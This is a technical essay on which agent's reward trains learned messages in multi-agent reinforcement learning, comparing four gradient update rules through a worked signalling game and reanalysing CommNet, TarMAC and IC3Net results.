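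TarMAC uses an actor-critic method. The critic is a separate prediction, Q̂(h_1, …, h_N, a_1, …, a_N), of the team's return from the hidden states and actions of all agents. It takes the place of the observed return in the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ Q̂ · ∇log π(a_i | h_i) ]

TarMAC needs the critic only during training, when the critic learns by reducing its TD error. Unlike CommNet's rule, TarMAC's published formula subtracts no baseline, so Q̂ multiplies the log-probability directly. Subtracting the average of Q̂ over the agent's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed, would turn the multiplier into an advantage without changing the expected gradient.

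Das and colleagues don't specify whether the gradient of the critic's loss stops at the hidden states. If it doesn't, it continues into the messages that formed those states and trains them to improve the critic's predictions, as the gradient from CommNet's baseline does. It also reaches every agent's hidden state directly, because the critic takes all of them as input, so it would still reach them if the messages were cut out of the backward pass. Anyone who reimplements TarMAC has to decide whether to stop this gradient at the hidden states.

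The training objective also contains an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the actions, and the bonus encourages exploration. Since a receiver's probabilities depend on its incoming messages, the gradient of this term can also reach the sender, and it pushes the sender toward messages that leave the receiver less certain about which action to take.

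A single critic for the whole team also assumes a single reward. Simões, Lau and Reis make this objection to COMA, another method with one central critic, in *Multi agent deep learning with cooperative communication*, because COMA can't give the agents different reward functions. They present the cross-agent gradient as a way for cooperating agents to improve their teammates' policies.

### Results under a team reward

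Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on three games with a team reward. In the lever game, the program draws five agents from a pool of 500, and each must pull a different one of five levers while knowing only its own number. In the traffic game, up to ten cars cross a junction, each seeing only the cells next to it, and a run fails if any cars collide. In the combat game, five agents fight five programmed bots. They compared CommNet with independent agents that did not communicate, and with agents that sent sampled symbols and learned from the same reward through a score-function gradient.

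| Task and network | Measure | No communication | Sampled symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers, feedforward | Share of levers pulled | 0.59 | not tested | 0.94 |
| Traffic, feedforward | Failed runs | 20.6% | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| Traffic, LSTM | Failed runs | 9.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Four linked junctions, plain recurrent | Failed runs | 26.9% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Combat, LSTM | Battles won | 44.3% | 46.4% | 49.5% |

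The lever baseline is weak, since five agents pulling levers at random would cover 67% of them on average. The clearest evidence comes from the single junction, where even cars that could see nothing around them succeeded 90% of the time with CommNet. On the four linked junctions, and in the combat task with LSTM agents (recurrent networks with a more durable memory), the differences are smaller than the spread between training runs.

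The comparison with sampled symbols doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient either. A receiver saw only which symbols the others had sent, not how many agents had sent each one, whereas a CommNet agent received an average of 50-number vectors, so part of CommNet's lead may come from the wider channel.

TarMAC's best result was on the four linked junctions. It succeeded in 84.6% of runs with one round of communication and 97.1% with two, against 78.9% for CommNet and 74.1% without communication. The CommNet figure, including its margin of error, corresponds to the failure rate that Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported for their limited-range version, so Das and colleagues probably took it from that paper. TarMAC also used a different learning algorithm and recurrent network, so the whole gap can't be attributed to attention.

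Das and colleagues' ablations are more informative because they replaced attention with plain averaging and kept everything else the same. On a 50 × 50 grid where all four agents looked for red, both versions succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the agents had different targets, success was 85.8% with attention, 82.4% with averaging and 69.1% without communication. In simulated houses, where four agents had to find a fireplace from first-person images, success rose from 62.1% without communication to 64.3% with averaging and 68.9% with attention. At the linked junctions, shrinking the message value to a single number hardly hurt performance, and the second round of communication helped a great deal.

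### What later systems kept

Later systems mostly kept the differentiable messages and changed which agents receive them. IC3Net keeps CommNet's averaging and adds a gate, a sampled yes/no choice of whether an agent sends its message. *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) replaces the average with attention over a learned graph of who communicates with whom. Its training code is adapted from IC3Net's and includes CommNet and a combination of TarMAC and IC3Net as baselines. In the IC3Net code, the README's command for CommNet on the easy traffic game starts a different game, predator-prey, so anyone rerunning CommNet from that code should check the task name first.

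Averaging messages sometimes works better than attention. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a game where each agent sees one label, has to say how many of the others have the same one, and earns its own reward. With three agents and 24 possible labels, averaging scored 0.993 out of 1 and attention 0.847. With 16 agents and three labels, the scores were 0.564 and 0.492. Attention has more weights to learn, and it trained more slowly. The task also suits averaging, since an agent that counts labels needs every message equally.

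Vanneste and colleagues used the average reward of a training batch as the baseline instead of a network output. No baseline loss then sends gradients through the messages, though the entropy bonus still can. They also examined the messages that CommNet agents learned when three agents had to communicate eight labels in four numbers. The agents used only two of the numbers, one following a roughly exponential curve across the labels and the other a roughly logarithmic one. As a result, the average of two messages nearly always identified both labels. This code probably comes from the receivers' losses, because a sender's own loss does not train it to send messages that can still be decoded after a receiver averages them.

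## Working out whose return trains a message

Sukhbaatar et al. and Das et al. mostly gave the whole team one reward, so it made no difference whose return trained a message. With individual rewards, the builder has to decide which agent's return multiplies which log-probability, and that decision can determine whether the same sender learns to send accurate messages or useless ones.

### Four update rules

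Take a sender i and a receiver j. The sender computes a message m_i from its observation o_i and also takes an action a_i. The receiver reads the message and takes an action a_j, and then each agent gets its own return. Two derivatives with respect to the sender's copy of the weights enter the calculation:

D_i = ∂log π(a_i | o_i)/∂θ_i

D_j = ∂log π(a_j | o_j, m_i)/∂m_i · ∂m_i/∂θ_i

D_i comes from the sender's own action. D_j starts at the receiver's action and runs back through the message. Each rule below updates θ_i in proportion to the expression given.

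- **Rule (a)** has a sampled message, and the sender's own return trains it: G_i · [D_i + ∂log p(m_i | o_i)/∂θ_i], where p is the probability of the message.
- **Rule (b)** has a differentiable message, and each action's log-probability is multiplied by the return of the agent that acted: G_i · D_i + G_j · D_j.
- **Rule (c)** has a differentiable message, and the sum of the returns multiplies every action's log-probability: (G_i + G_j) · (D_i + D_j).
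- **Rule (d)** has a differentiable message, and the sender's return multiplies every action's log-probability, but the update changes only the sender's copy of the weights: G_i · (D_i + D_j).

Rule (b) is the default when each agent has the loss −G log π and the program minimises the sum of these losses by automatic differentiation. The gradient of the receiver's loss then reaches the message, weighted by G_j. IC3Net works this way. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) describe each agent's policy as a separate big network that contains a copy of every agent's recurrent network but outputs only one agent's action. The sender's copy is part of the receiver's policy, so the receiver's return trains it. DIAL follows the same pattern, with the receiver's squared TD error as the loss.

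To see what each rule optimises, take the two actions together. As in CommNet, their joint log-probability is the sum of the separate ones, so the score-function gradient gives, for any return G,

∂E[G]/∂θ_i = E[G · (D_i + D_j)]

With G = G_i, this is rule (d), which therefore follows the gradient of the sender's expected return. With G = G_i + G_j, it is rule (c), which follows the gradient of the expected total return. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) proves convergence for actor-critic versions of both rules. Rule (a) also estimates the gradient of the sender's expected return when the sender samples the message.

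Rule (b) fits neither. Multiplying out rule (c) gives four products, and rule (b) keeps two of them.

| Product | Effect it measures | Rules that include it |
|---|---|---|
| G_i · D_i | the sender's own action on the sender's return | (b), (c), (d) |
| G_j · D_j | the message, through the receiver's action, on the receiver's return | (b), (c) |
| G_i · D_j | the message, through the receiver's action, on the sender's return | (c), (d) |
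| G_j · D_i | the sender's own action on the receiver's return | (c) |

Under rule (b), the receiver's outcomes therefore train the message, regardless of how the receiver's action affects the sender. The sender's own return trains only the sender's action.

With a team reward, G_i and G_j are equal, so rules (b) and (d) give the same update. Rule (c) gives twice that update, which a smaller learning rate would undo. Results with a team reward therefore can't show which of the three rules a system would need under individual rewards.

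Rule (d) needs an extra step when agents share a network. If the program multiplies every log-probability by G_i, backpropagates into all the shared weights, and then does the same for every other agent's return, the updates add up to the sum of all returns times the sum of all log-probability gradients, which is rule (c). To follow rule (d) instead, the program must hold the weights of the receiver's copy constant in that backward pass, so that the sender's return changes how the network writes messages but not how it reads them.

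### When rules (b) and (c) agree

The difference between rule (c) and rule (b) is

G_i · D_j + G_j · D_i

Both products average to zero if neither agent's action affects the other's return. For the first, fix the observations, the message and the sender's action, and average over the actions the receiver might draw. If a_j has no effect on G_i, the average of G_i is the same for every a_j and comes out as a factor. What remains is the average of D_j:

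Σ π(a_j) · ∂log π(a_j)/∂θ_i = ∂/∂θ_i Σ π(a_j) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The same argument with the agents swapped removes G_j · D_i. Under this condition, rule (b) on average follows the gradient of the total return, even though the program never adds the returns together. If an action does affect another agent's return, rule (b) misses only that effect.

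Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, prove the result for any number of agents. An agent's relevant set contains the agents whose expected future rewards depend on its current action. The policy gradient for the total return can leave out the rewards of every agent outside that set without introducing bias. Their proof treats those rewards as a baseline, which an update may subtract from the return because the action doesn't influence it.

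The condition covers everything that follows from an action, so it is stricter than it may look. Freed and colleagues use the example of cars that are each penalized for their own collisions. Two cars on a collision course affect each other's future rewards several steps before they touch, while cars on distant roads don't. The set of relevant agents therefore changes over time and depends on how the agents currently behave. When agents exchange messages, the receiver's action can also change what the receiver sees next, and so what it tells the sender later.

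Freed and colleagues also compared training on an agent's own return with training on the sum. Their agents see one another's observations directly and learn no messages, so the comparison isolates the treatment of actions. It shows what the missing products cost:

- In one task, 30 agents move towards goals in pairs, and each earns reward only for its partner's progress. Agents that trained on their own returns made no significant progress, because no agent's movement affected its own reward.
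- In a second task, eight agents cross a square and must avoid one another. When the two agents that collided paid the penalty, training on own returns was the fastest method at first, though it and the summed method both became unstable shortly before convergence. When everyone except the colliding agents paid, training on own returns led to a worse policy.
- In a third task, an agent could earn reward sooner in the other team's goal region, at that team's expense. Agents that trained on their own returns learned a very poor strategy for the group.

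Suppose the agents in the paired task also sent differentiable messages. Under rule (b), the return that multiplies the receiver's log-probability would not depend on the movement that the message influenced, because that movement would help only the receiver's partner. The gradient would pass through the message in every episode but average out to zero, so it wouldn't train the message, at least as long as the partner's behaviour didn't depend on the receiver's.

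### One game, four gradients

The rules all give different results in a small invented game. A state s is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and only the sender sees it. The sender's only weights are m_0 and m_1, the messages it sends in states 0 and 1. The receiver reads the message m and plays a = 1 with probability σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, and a = 0 otherwise. The receiver earns 1 if a = s. The sender earns 2 if a = 1, whatever the state. The sender takes no action, so D_i is zero.

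Both messages start at 0, so the receiver plays each action half the time. The derivative of the log-probability of action a with respect to the message m is a − σ(m), which is +0.5 for a = 1 and −0.5 for a = 0. The table lists the four possible episodes and the update each rule makes to the message sent.

| s | a | Probability | Sender's return | Receiver's return | Rule (b) | Rule (d) | Rule (c) |
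|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives the average gradients for (m_0, m_1):

- Rule (b) gives (−0.15, +0.10). The messages move apart, so the receiver can tell the states from each other.
- Rule (d) gives (+0.30, +0.20). Both messages go up, because the sender earns more when the receiver plays 1 in either state.
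- Rule (c) gives (+0.15, +0.30), the sum of the other two.

The receiver's action affects the sender's return here, so rules (b) and (c) give different results. The sender takes no action, so the only missing product is G_i · D_j, and rule (d) consists of that product alone.

Rule (b) gives the same gradient whatever the sender's payoff is. If the sender lost 2 points for every a = 1, rule (d) would reverse to (−0.30, −0.20), but rule (b) would still give (−0.15, +0.10). Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) make the same point about DIAL, which trains the sender using only the receiver's reward, in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate it by adding a constant to all the sender's rewards, which is a poor test because a constant doesn't change the average gradient under any of the four rules. Reversing the sign of the sender's reward is a better test.

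The condition holds if the sender instead earns 2 whenever s = 1, whatever the receiver does. Rules (b) and (c) then have the same average gradient, (−0.15, +0.10). But for m_1, the standard deviation of a single episode's update is 0.2 under rule (b) and 0.8 under rule (c), so rule (c) needs 16 times as many episodes for the same precision. The sender's 2 points contribute only noise, and a baseline that knows the state would remove them.

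Freed and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. On the paired task with 30 agents, they computed gradients from the same saved networks with and without the irrelevant agents' rewards. Leaving those rewards out lowered the gradients' variance throughout, and by more than a factor of ten late in training. A follow-up, *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), repeats the measurement with a newer learning algorithm and finds mainly that the method avoids occasional spikes in the variance.

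Their method suggests a compromise for messages too, which is to multiply the receiver's log-probability by the returns of the agents that the receiver's action affects. This gives rule (c) in the original game, where the action affects both agents, and rule (b), with its lower noise, in the changed game, where it affects only the receiver. Finding out who affects whom is the hard part. Freed and colleagues estimate it from the attention weights in their critic, and they include every agent's reward until the critic has had time to learn.

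### The sampled message

Rule (a) needs a sender that samples, so the sender draws its message from a normal distribution with mean m_s and standard deviation 1, and the receiver reads the draw. The derivative of the message's log-probability with respect to m_s is the draw minus m_s. Multiplying this by the sender's return and averaging gives (+0.25, +0.17). The result points in the same direction as rule (d)'s but is a little shorter because the noise blurs the receiver's response. With less noise, the average approaches (+0.30, +0.20).

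In this game, rule (a) gives a much noisier gradient estimate than rule (d). For m_0, its single-episode estimate has a standard deviation of 1.07 around an average of 0.25, compared with 0.46 around 0.30 for rule (d), so rule (a) needs about eight times as many episodes to reach the same relative precision. Less noise in the message would make rule (a)'s estimate even noisier, because the log-probability of a narrow distribution changes steeply with its mean.

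Lin and colleagues object to rule (a) for a different reason. They argue that an update which treats the message as an ordinary action is biased because it contains no term for the receiver's action. But in this game the sender's return is 2 when the receiver plays 1 and 0 otherwise, so the return that multiplies the log-probability already depends on the receiver's action. By the theorem of Schulman and colleagues on sampled choices, the estimate is therefore unbiased without any derivative of the receiver's action. Neither rule (a) nor rule (d) accounts for the receiver changing its own weights in response to the messages.

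The choice of baseline matters more. According to Schulman and colleagues, a baseline may depend on anything that the sampled choice doesn't influence. Suppose a critic predicts the sender's return from the state and the message that the sender drew. In the game it would learn to predict 2σ(m). If the builder subtracts this prediction from the return in rule (a), the message's effect is removed and the remainder averages to zero for every message, so the sender learns nothing. The same baseline does no harm in rule (d), because the sampled choice there is the receiver's action, which comes after the message.

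One way around this is to compare several messages sent in the same situation. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) describes a speaker that samples four messages in each episode and learns from how well each did relative to the group. The paper also tests a version that passes the receiver's loss back to the speaker through the same discrete symbols, using an approximate derivative. As with rules (a) and (b), the speaker learns from a reward in one version and from the receiver's loss in the other.

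### Where each rule ends

So far we have assumed that the receiver responds to messages in a fixed way. In practice it also learns, so the outcome of training depends on both agents.

Under rule (b), the receiver's return trains both the writing and the reading of messages, so both are trained toward the same objective. m_0 falls and m_1 rises until the receiver plays a = s every time. The receiver then earns 1 in every episode, and the sender earns 2 in the 40% of episodes with s = 1, or 0.8 on average. The messages are honest in that they reveal the state.

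Under rules (a) and (d), the sender starts by raising both messages. A fixed receiver would end up always playing a = 1, which would give the sender 2 and the receiver 0.4. But the receiver trains on its own return, and it earns more by ignoring messages that are alike in both states. Its best action without information is a = 0, which is right 60% of the time, so the sender earns 0 and the receiver 0.6.

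If two messages led to different probabilities of a = 1, the sender would prefer the one with the higher probability in both states. It would send that message regardless of the state, so the message would carry no information. Training can therefore settle only where messages are uninformative, which leaves the receiver no lasting reason to rely on them again. The path there may be indirect. Because s = 0 is more common, m_0 rises faster than m_1, so for a while a high message is weak evidence that s = 0, and the receiver can use this against the sender.

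This argument is old in game theory. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) applies it to messages between groups that may or may not be hostile. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more, so the receiver can't use costless messages to tell the types apart. More generally, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a differentiable channel as a case of cheap talk and cites a 1982 theorem by Crawford and Sobel. If the agents' interests partly conflict, only coarse communication is possible, however wide the channel is, and the degree of conflict determines how coarse it is.

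The theorem covers senders that pursue their own returns, so it applies to rules (a) and (d). Rule (b) replaces the sender's objective with the receiver's. Honest messages are not an equilibrium of the worked game, because a sender facing a trusting receiver could raise its return from 0.8 to 2 by always sending m_1. Under rule (b), the update doesn't push the sender to do this. Using game theory to predict which messages a trained system will send therefore requires first checking which objective the gradient gives the sender.

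Rule (c) ends with a = 1 in every episode. The sender earns 2 and the receiver earns 0.4, for a total of 2.4, the highest possible. The receiver would earn 0.6 with no messages, and it chooses a = 1 every time only because rule (c) also trains its actions on the sum. If the builder trains the sender's message on the sum but the receiver's weights on the receiver's return, the sender again learns to send whatever message leads to a = 1, regardless of s, because the sum is higher with a = 1 in both states. The receiver then learns to ignore the messages, and the total drops to 0.6.

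| Rule | First gradient for (m_0, m_1) | End of training | Sender | Receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) sampled, sender's return | direction of (+0.30, +0.20) | uninformative, a = 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (b) acting agent's return | (−0.15, +0.10) | honest, a = s | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| (c) summed returns | (+0.15, +0.30) | a = 1 always | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| (d) sender's return | (+0.30, +0.20) | uninformative, a = 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

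The sender earns more under rule (b), which ignores its return, than under the two rules that try to maximise it. This happens here because the sender profits from being believed, and only rule (b) gives a self-interested receiver reason to believe it. The result doesn't hold in general.

Lin and colleagues trained agents on a game with almost the same structure. One student in three is strong. A professor knows whether a student is strong and sends an employer a one-bit recommendation. The employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor earns 1 for every hire. Training with DIAL led to honest recommendations, which earn each side 1/3 on average. When the professor instead treated its message as an action and trained on its own return, the employer ended up hiring nobody and both earned 0. The same happened when the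 professor also backpropagated through the employer's policy. The professor can earn more by mixing some lies with the truth (persuasion), but in these experiments that took an additional constraint on its training.

These results match the worked game for both kinds of sender. Lin and colleagues didn't run rule (c) on this game. DIAL trains its sender to minimise the employer's prediction error rather than raise the employer's return, but the two aims coincide when there is one bit to convey about a student's quality.

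### Replies and memory

The worked game has one message and one action, and under rule (b) the sender's return never reaches the message. This changes when the receiver can answer. Suppose the receiver computes a reply m_j from the sender's message, and the sender reads it before taking an action a_i. The derivative D_i, which belongs to the sender's own action, then gets an additional path through the message:

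∂log π(a_i)/∂m_j · ∂m_j/∂m_i · ∂m_i/∂θ_i

Rule (b) multiplies D_i by G_i, so the sender's own loss now trains its earlier message. The sender's later TD error does the same in the DIAL recursion of Foerster and colleagues.

A small extension of the game shows the size of the effect. The receiver sends back half the message, 0.5m, and the sender then takes a second action b, which is 1 with probability σ(0.5m). The sender earns 1 more if b = s. It has no memory of the state, so it uses the receiver to store that information for its own later use. With both messages at 0, the path through the reply adds 0.6 · (−1) · 0.25 · 0.5 = −0.075 to the gradient for m_0 and 0.4 · 1 · 0.25 · 0.5 = +0.05 to the gradient for m_1. The total under rule (b) becomes (−0.225, +0.15).

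Here the sender benefits from remembering the state, which supports the receiver's need to know it, but the two agents' interests can conflict. If the sender earned 4 points for b = 1 regardless of the state, the path would add (+0.30, +0.20) instead, and m_0 would start to rise. Training would then make the sender's messages less useful to the receiver in order to improve the sender's own next action.

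The exception is narrow. Even with a reply, the 2 points the sender earns when the receiver plays a = 1 contribute nothing to the expected gradient, because the sender's return multiplies only the log-probability of its own actions, and its second action doesn't influence what the receiver has just done. A reply teaches the sender to send messages that bring back useful answers, but not to influence what the receiver does in the environment, because the product G_i · D_j is missing from rule (b) however many rounds the agents have.

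Replies don't have to be immediate or deliberate. In a recurrent network, the receiver's hidden state can carry a message's effect for many steps before it influences something the receiver sends. In IC3Net, an agent's memory is its hidden state, which it also sends when its gate is open, so practically every message depends on earlier ones. The sender's return also trains the weights that produced a message without any reply, because the same hidden state shapes the sender's next action. The receiver's return trains those weights too.

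A program may cut the backward pass at intervals, as IC3Net's example commands set it to do. If a cut falls between sending a message and receiving the reply, no gradient from the sender's loss flows back through that reply to the original message.

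## What happened when agents were paid individually

IC3Net is the most detailed published test of differentiable messages under individual rewards. It modifies CommNet so that each agent learns from its own reward instead of the team average and can withhold its message using a gate. Singh and colleagues conclude that the agents learn to communicate when it benefits them. Their conclusion holds for the gate, but other agents' rewards train the content of the messages.

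### The gate and the message

All agents run the same LSTM, each on its own observation. At every step, agent j adds the message it received, c_j, to its encoded observation:

x_j^t = e(o_j^t) + c_j^t

The LSTM uses this sum to update the agent's hidden state h_j and its memory cell s_j:

(h_j^(t+1), s_j^(t+1)) = LSTM(x_j^t, h_j^t, s_j^t)

A small gate network f^g turns the hidden state h_j^t into probabilities for sending and withholding the next message. The agent samples its gate g_j^(t+1) from them, which is 1 if it sends and 0 if it doesn't. The message that agent j reads at the next step is the average of the other agents' gated hidden states, multiplied by a matrix C:

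c_j^(t+1) = 1/(J−1) · C · Σ_{i≠j} g_i^(t+1) · h_i^(t+1)

Here e is the observation encoder, C is learned, and π(h_j^t) gives the probabilities of the agent's actions.

A closed gate replaces the sender's hidden state with zeros in the average. J counts all agents that are still active, including silent ones, so if only one agent out of ten sends a message, each receiver gets a ninth of that agent's hidden state.

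The agent chooses the gate for the next step from its current hidden state, before it has computed the hidden state that the gate will let through or block. When an agent first sees something important, it can't react by withholding that step's message, because it has already decided whether to send it.

Singh and colleagues train the actions and the gates with REINFORCE and the messages by backpropagation.

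### Which reward trains which part

Singh and colleagues describe each agent as having its own big network, which maximises that agent's reward. They add that the implementation changes little and can still run a single network for all agents.

The description is accurate, but it doesn't mean that an agent's messages serve that agent's own reward, because each big network also contains the other agents' LSTMs. For one message, the receivers' next actions push the sender's hidden state h_i by

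g_i/(J−1) · Σ_{j≠i} G_j · Cᵀ · ∂log π(a_j)/∂c_j

where Cᵀ is the transpose of C and G_j is the receiver's return from that action on. The sender's return does not appear in the formula. It still trains the same hidden state through the sender's own next action, and through any replies that the sender later reads.

IC3Net trains the gate on the sender's own return, through the update G_i · ∂log p(g_i)/∂θ. It uses rule (a) for the decision to send and rule (b) for what it sends. Because g_i also multiplies the whole expression above, no gradient from a receiver's loss reaches the message when the gate is closed. The sender's reward therefore determines when its messages can be trained on other agents' rewards.

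The experiment with a talking prey is evidence that the gate learns from the sender's reward rather than the receiver's. The big-network picture alone does not determine this, because agent j's network also contains agent i's gate, and a program could treat that gate as a random choice that affects agent j's return and train it on G_j.

### Predators that talk and a prey that stops

In the predator-prey task, several predators with limited vision search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, and afterwards it stays there and earns a positive reward. The published formula is

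r_i(t) = δ_i · r_explore + (1 − δ_i) · n_t^λ · r_prey · |λ|

with r_explore = −0.05, r_prey = 0.05 and n_t the number of predators on the prey. The exponent λ is 1 in the cooperative setting, 0 in the mixed one and −1 in the competitive one.

The formula has two mistakes. Singh and colleagues define δ_i as whether agent i has found the prey, but the formula works only if δ_i is 1 until the agent finds the prey and 0 afterwards. The factor |λ| makes the reward zero in the mixed setting, although the text gives the reward as 0.05. Without that factor, a predator that has reached the prey earns the following per step.

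| Setting | Alone on the prey | With two other predators |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.05 | 0.017 |

To study the gate, Singh and colleagues let the prey communicate as well. It shared the predators' weights and trained alongside them, and it earned 0.05 per step until a predator caught it, then nothing. Since it couldn't move, its gate was the only choice that mattered. On a 5 × 5 grid, they found these patterns:

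- The prey learned to keep its gate closed in all three settings.
- In the cooperative setting, the predators kept their gates open almost all the time. The prey also sent messages at first and took longer to stop. Singh and colleagues attribute the delay to the shared weights, which the predators' training was pushing towards communication.
- In the mixed setting, the predators communicated some of the time.
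- In the competitive setting, the predators rarely communicated, and mostly before they reached the prey.

They report similar behaviour in the strategy game StarCraft, with cooperative and competitive searches on a 50 × 50 map.

The prey's silence indicates that its own reward trains its gate, as an invented example shows. Suppose three predators arrive together after 5 steps if the prey's gate is open and after 15 steps if it is closed, and the gate is open half the time. The prey earns 0.25 with the gate open and 0.75 with it closed, while each predator loses 0.25 in penalties with the gate open and 0.75 with it closed. If the prey's own return trains the gate, the score-function gradient on the gate's log-odds is 0.5 · 0.5 · (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.125, so the gate closes. If the sum of all four returns trained it, the gradient would be 0.5 · 0.5 · (3 · 0.5 − 0.5) = +0.25, and the gate would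 open.

While the prey's gate is still open, the predators' returns train its messages to be more useful to the predators. The prey's own return can only train the gate to block the whole message. If the prey's return also trained the content, the prey might learn to send misleading messages instead.

Silence between opponents fits the theory of cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that meaningful communication isn't guaranteed when interests diverge. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adding a channel to a game preserves every existing equilibrium, because the agents can ignore the channel. A closed gate between predator and prey is therefore not necessarily a training failure, and a wider channel wouldn't fix it.

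In the mixed setting, a predator can lose reward by communicating, although Singh and colleagues say that it neither gains nor loses. By their account, a predator on the prey earns 0.05 per step until the last predator arrives, which ends the episode. If its messages bring the last predator there 20 steps sooner, it loses 20 · 0.05 = 1. So its own reward gives it a reason to close the gate once it has reached the prey, while the receivers' rewards still train its messages to be helpful whenever the gate is open.

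### Individual rewards with the gate fixed open

Most comparisons between IC3Net and CommNet change both the reward and the gate. The traffic junction is a cleaner test of the reward because Singh and colleagues kept the gate open there, so agents had the same channel in both systems and only the reward differed.

The task is a version of the traffic game from the CommNet experiments in which cars never see each other, so they depend on messages to avoid collisions. Each car receives a reward of −10 for each collision it is in and −0.01 · τ per step, where τ is how long it has been on the road. The game has up to 5 cars on the easy setting, 10 on medium and 20 on hard.

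An appendix contains the same test for the mixed predator-prey task, with ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid. The agents had individual rewards and a gate that was always open. The table combines these results with those of the agents that couldn't communicate. It gives the percentage of successful runs for traffic, and for predator-prey, the average episode length in steps, with a limit of 80.

| Task | No messages, average reward | No messages, individual rewards | Messages, average reward | Messages, individual rewards |
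|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, easy | 30.2% | 29.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Traffic, medium | 3.4% | 3.4% | 54.3% | 89.3% |
| Traffic, hard | 47.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
| Predator-prey, 20 × 20 | 77.4 steps | 75.0 steps | 76.5 steps | 50.2 steps |

When agents could send messages, individual rewards made no difference on the easy junction and a large difference on the three harder tasks. Results varied between the five training runs, with a spread of 14.2 points for agents trained on the average reward on the medium junction and 9.6 for agents trained on individual rewards on the hard one, but the gaps between the two reward schemes were larger than these spreads.

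Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to better credit assignment, and the structure of the task supports this explanation. Both cars lose 10 points in a collision, so a car's own return already reflects most of the harm its driving causes. The average reward also counts collisions between cars elsewhere on the map, which have nothing to do with that car's choices.

A rough estimate of this effect comes from treating 20 cars as ten pairs, where each car can collide only with its partner and both receive the same penalties. The average reward is then the mean of ten independent penalties, only one of which depends on a given car. Averaging shrinks the part that depends on that car to a tenth, but shrinks the random variation only to 1/√10, about a third. The average reward therefore needs ten times as many episodes as individual rewards for the same relative precision. It needs five times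 as many with ten cars and two and a half times as many with five.

The noise affects messages as well as driving. When the average reward multiplies the receiver's log-probability, the gradient that reaches the sender includes noise from what happens to every car. With individual rewards, it includes only noise from the receiver's own collisions and delays. This explanation is an inference, because Singh and colleagues didn't measure the variance of the gradients. Freed and colleagues did measure such a reduction in variance, but in tasks without learned messages.

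The exception was the hard junction without messages, where the average reward did better than individual rewards, at 47.0% against 35.0%. Singh and colleagues believe that the average is a better indicator of overall performance in that case. A car's own return leaves out some of its effects on others, such as the delay to a car that has to brake behind it. The same is true with messages, where individual rewards did better, so this omission alone can't explain the reversal.

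The traffic results are evidence about noise in the training signal, but they show little about conflicting interests. Singh and colleagues describe the junction as a fully cooperative task. They used individual rewards because each car's own return was a less noisy training signal for the goal all the cars shared.

The predator-prey result comes closer to testing differing interests, since a predator gets no reward for helping the others arrive. Individual rewards alone saved about two steps and messages alone about one, but the two together saved 27, so the predators' messages clearly helped the others.

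The cross-agent gradient should produce this result, but there is another possible explanation. A predator's hidden state has to record where it is and what it has seen for its own use, and receivers might learn to read that record even if no gradient reached the sender. Training with individual rewards and a stop-gradient on every incoming message would separate the two explanations, but Singh and colleagues didn't run that control.

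The predator-prey result also weakens one of Singh and colleagues' arguments for the gate, that CommNet performs poorly outside cooperative tasks partly because it exposes every agent's hidden state to everyone. With individual rewards, agents that always exposed their hidden states needed 50.2 steps and agents with a trained gate needed 52.4, a difference within the spread between runs. The change in reward accounted for the whole improvement over CommNet in this setting. They acknowledge that training the gate hurts performance here, but defend it because it lets the same model work in competitive settings. For cooperative tasks, they recommend fixing the gate open.

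### Comparisons that change the reward and the gate together

Singh and colleagues' other comparisons can't separate the effect of individual rewards from that of the gate. On the smaller predator-prey grids, the two models performed almost equally. IC3Net needed 8.9 and 13.0 steps, and CommNet needed 9.1 and 13.1. With the cooperative reward on the 20 × 20 grid, IC3Net's reward was 21.09 and CommNet's was 19.99, compared with 5.77 for agents with individual rewards and no messages. Cooperative predators keep their gates open most of the time, so individual rewards probably account for most of IC3Net's small gain over CommNet. For the competitive setting, Singh and colleagues published gate activity but no comparison of performance.

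The differences were larger in the StarCraft tasks. In the exploration tasks, ten medics had to find an enemy unit, and in the combat task, ten marines fought three stronger enemies called zealots. The table gives the percentage of episodes won.

| Task | No messages, average reward | No messages, individual rewards | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, 50 × 50 map | 18.0 | 35.4 | 9.2 | 64.2 |
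| Explore, 75 × 75 map | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| Combat | 51.8 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 87.4 |

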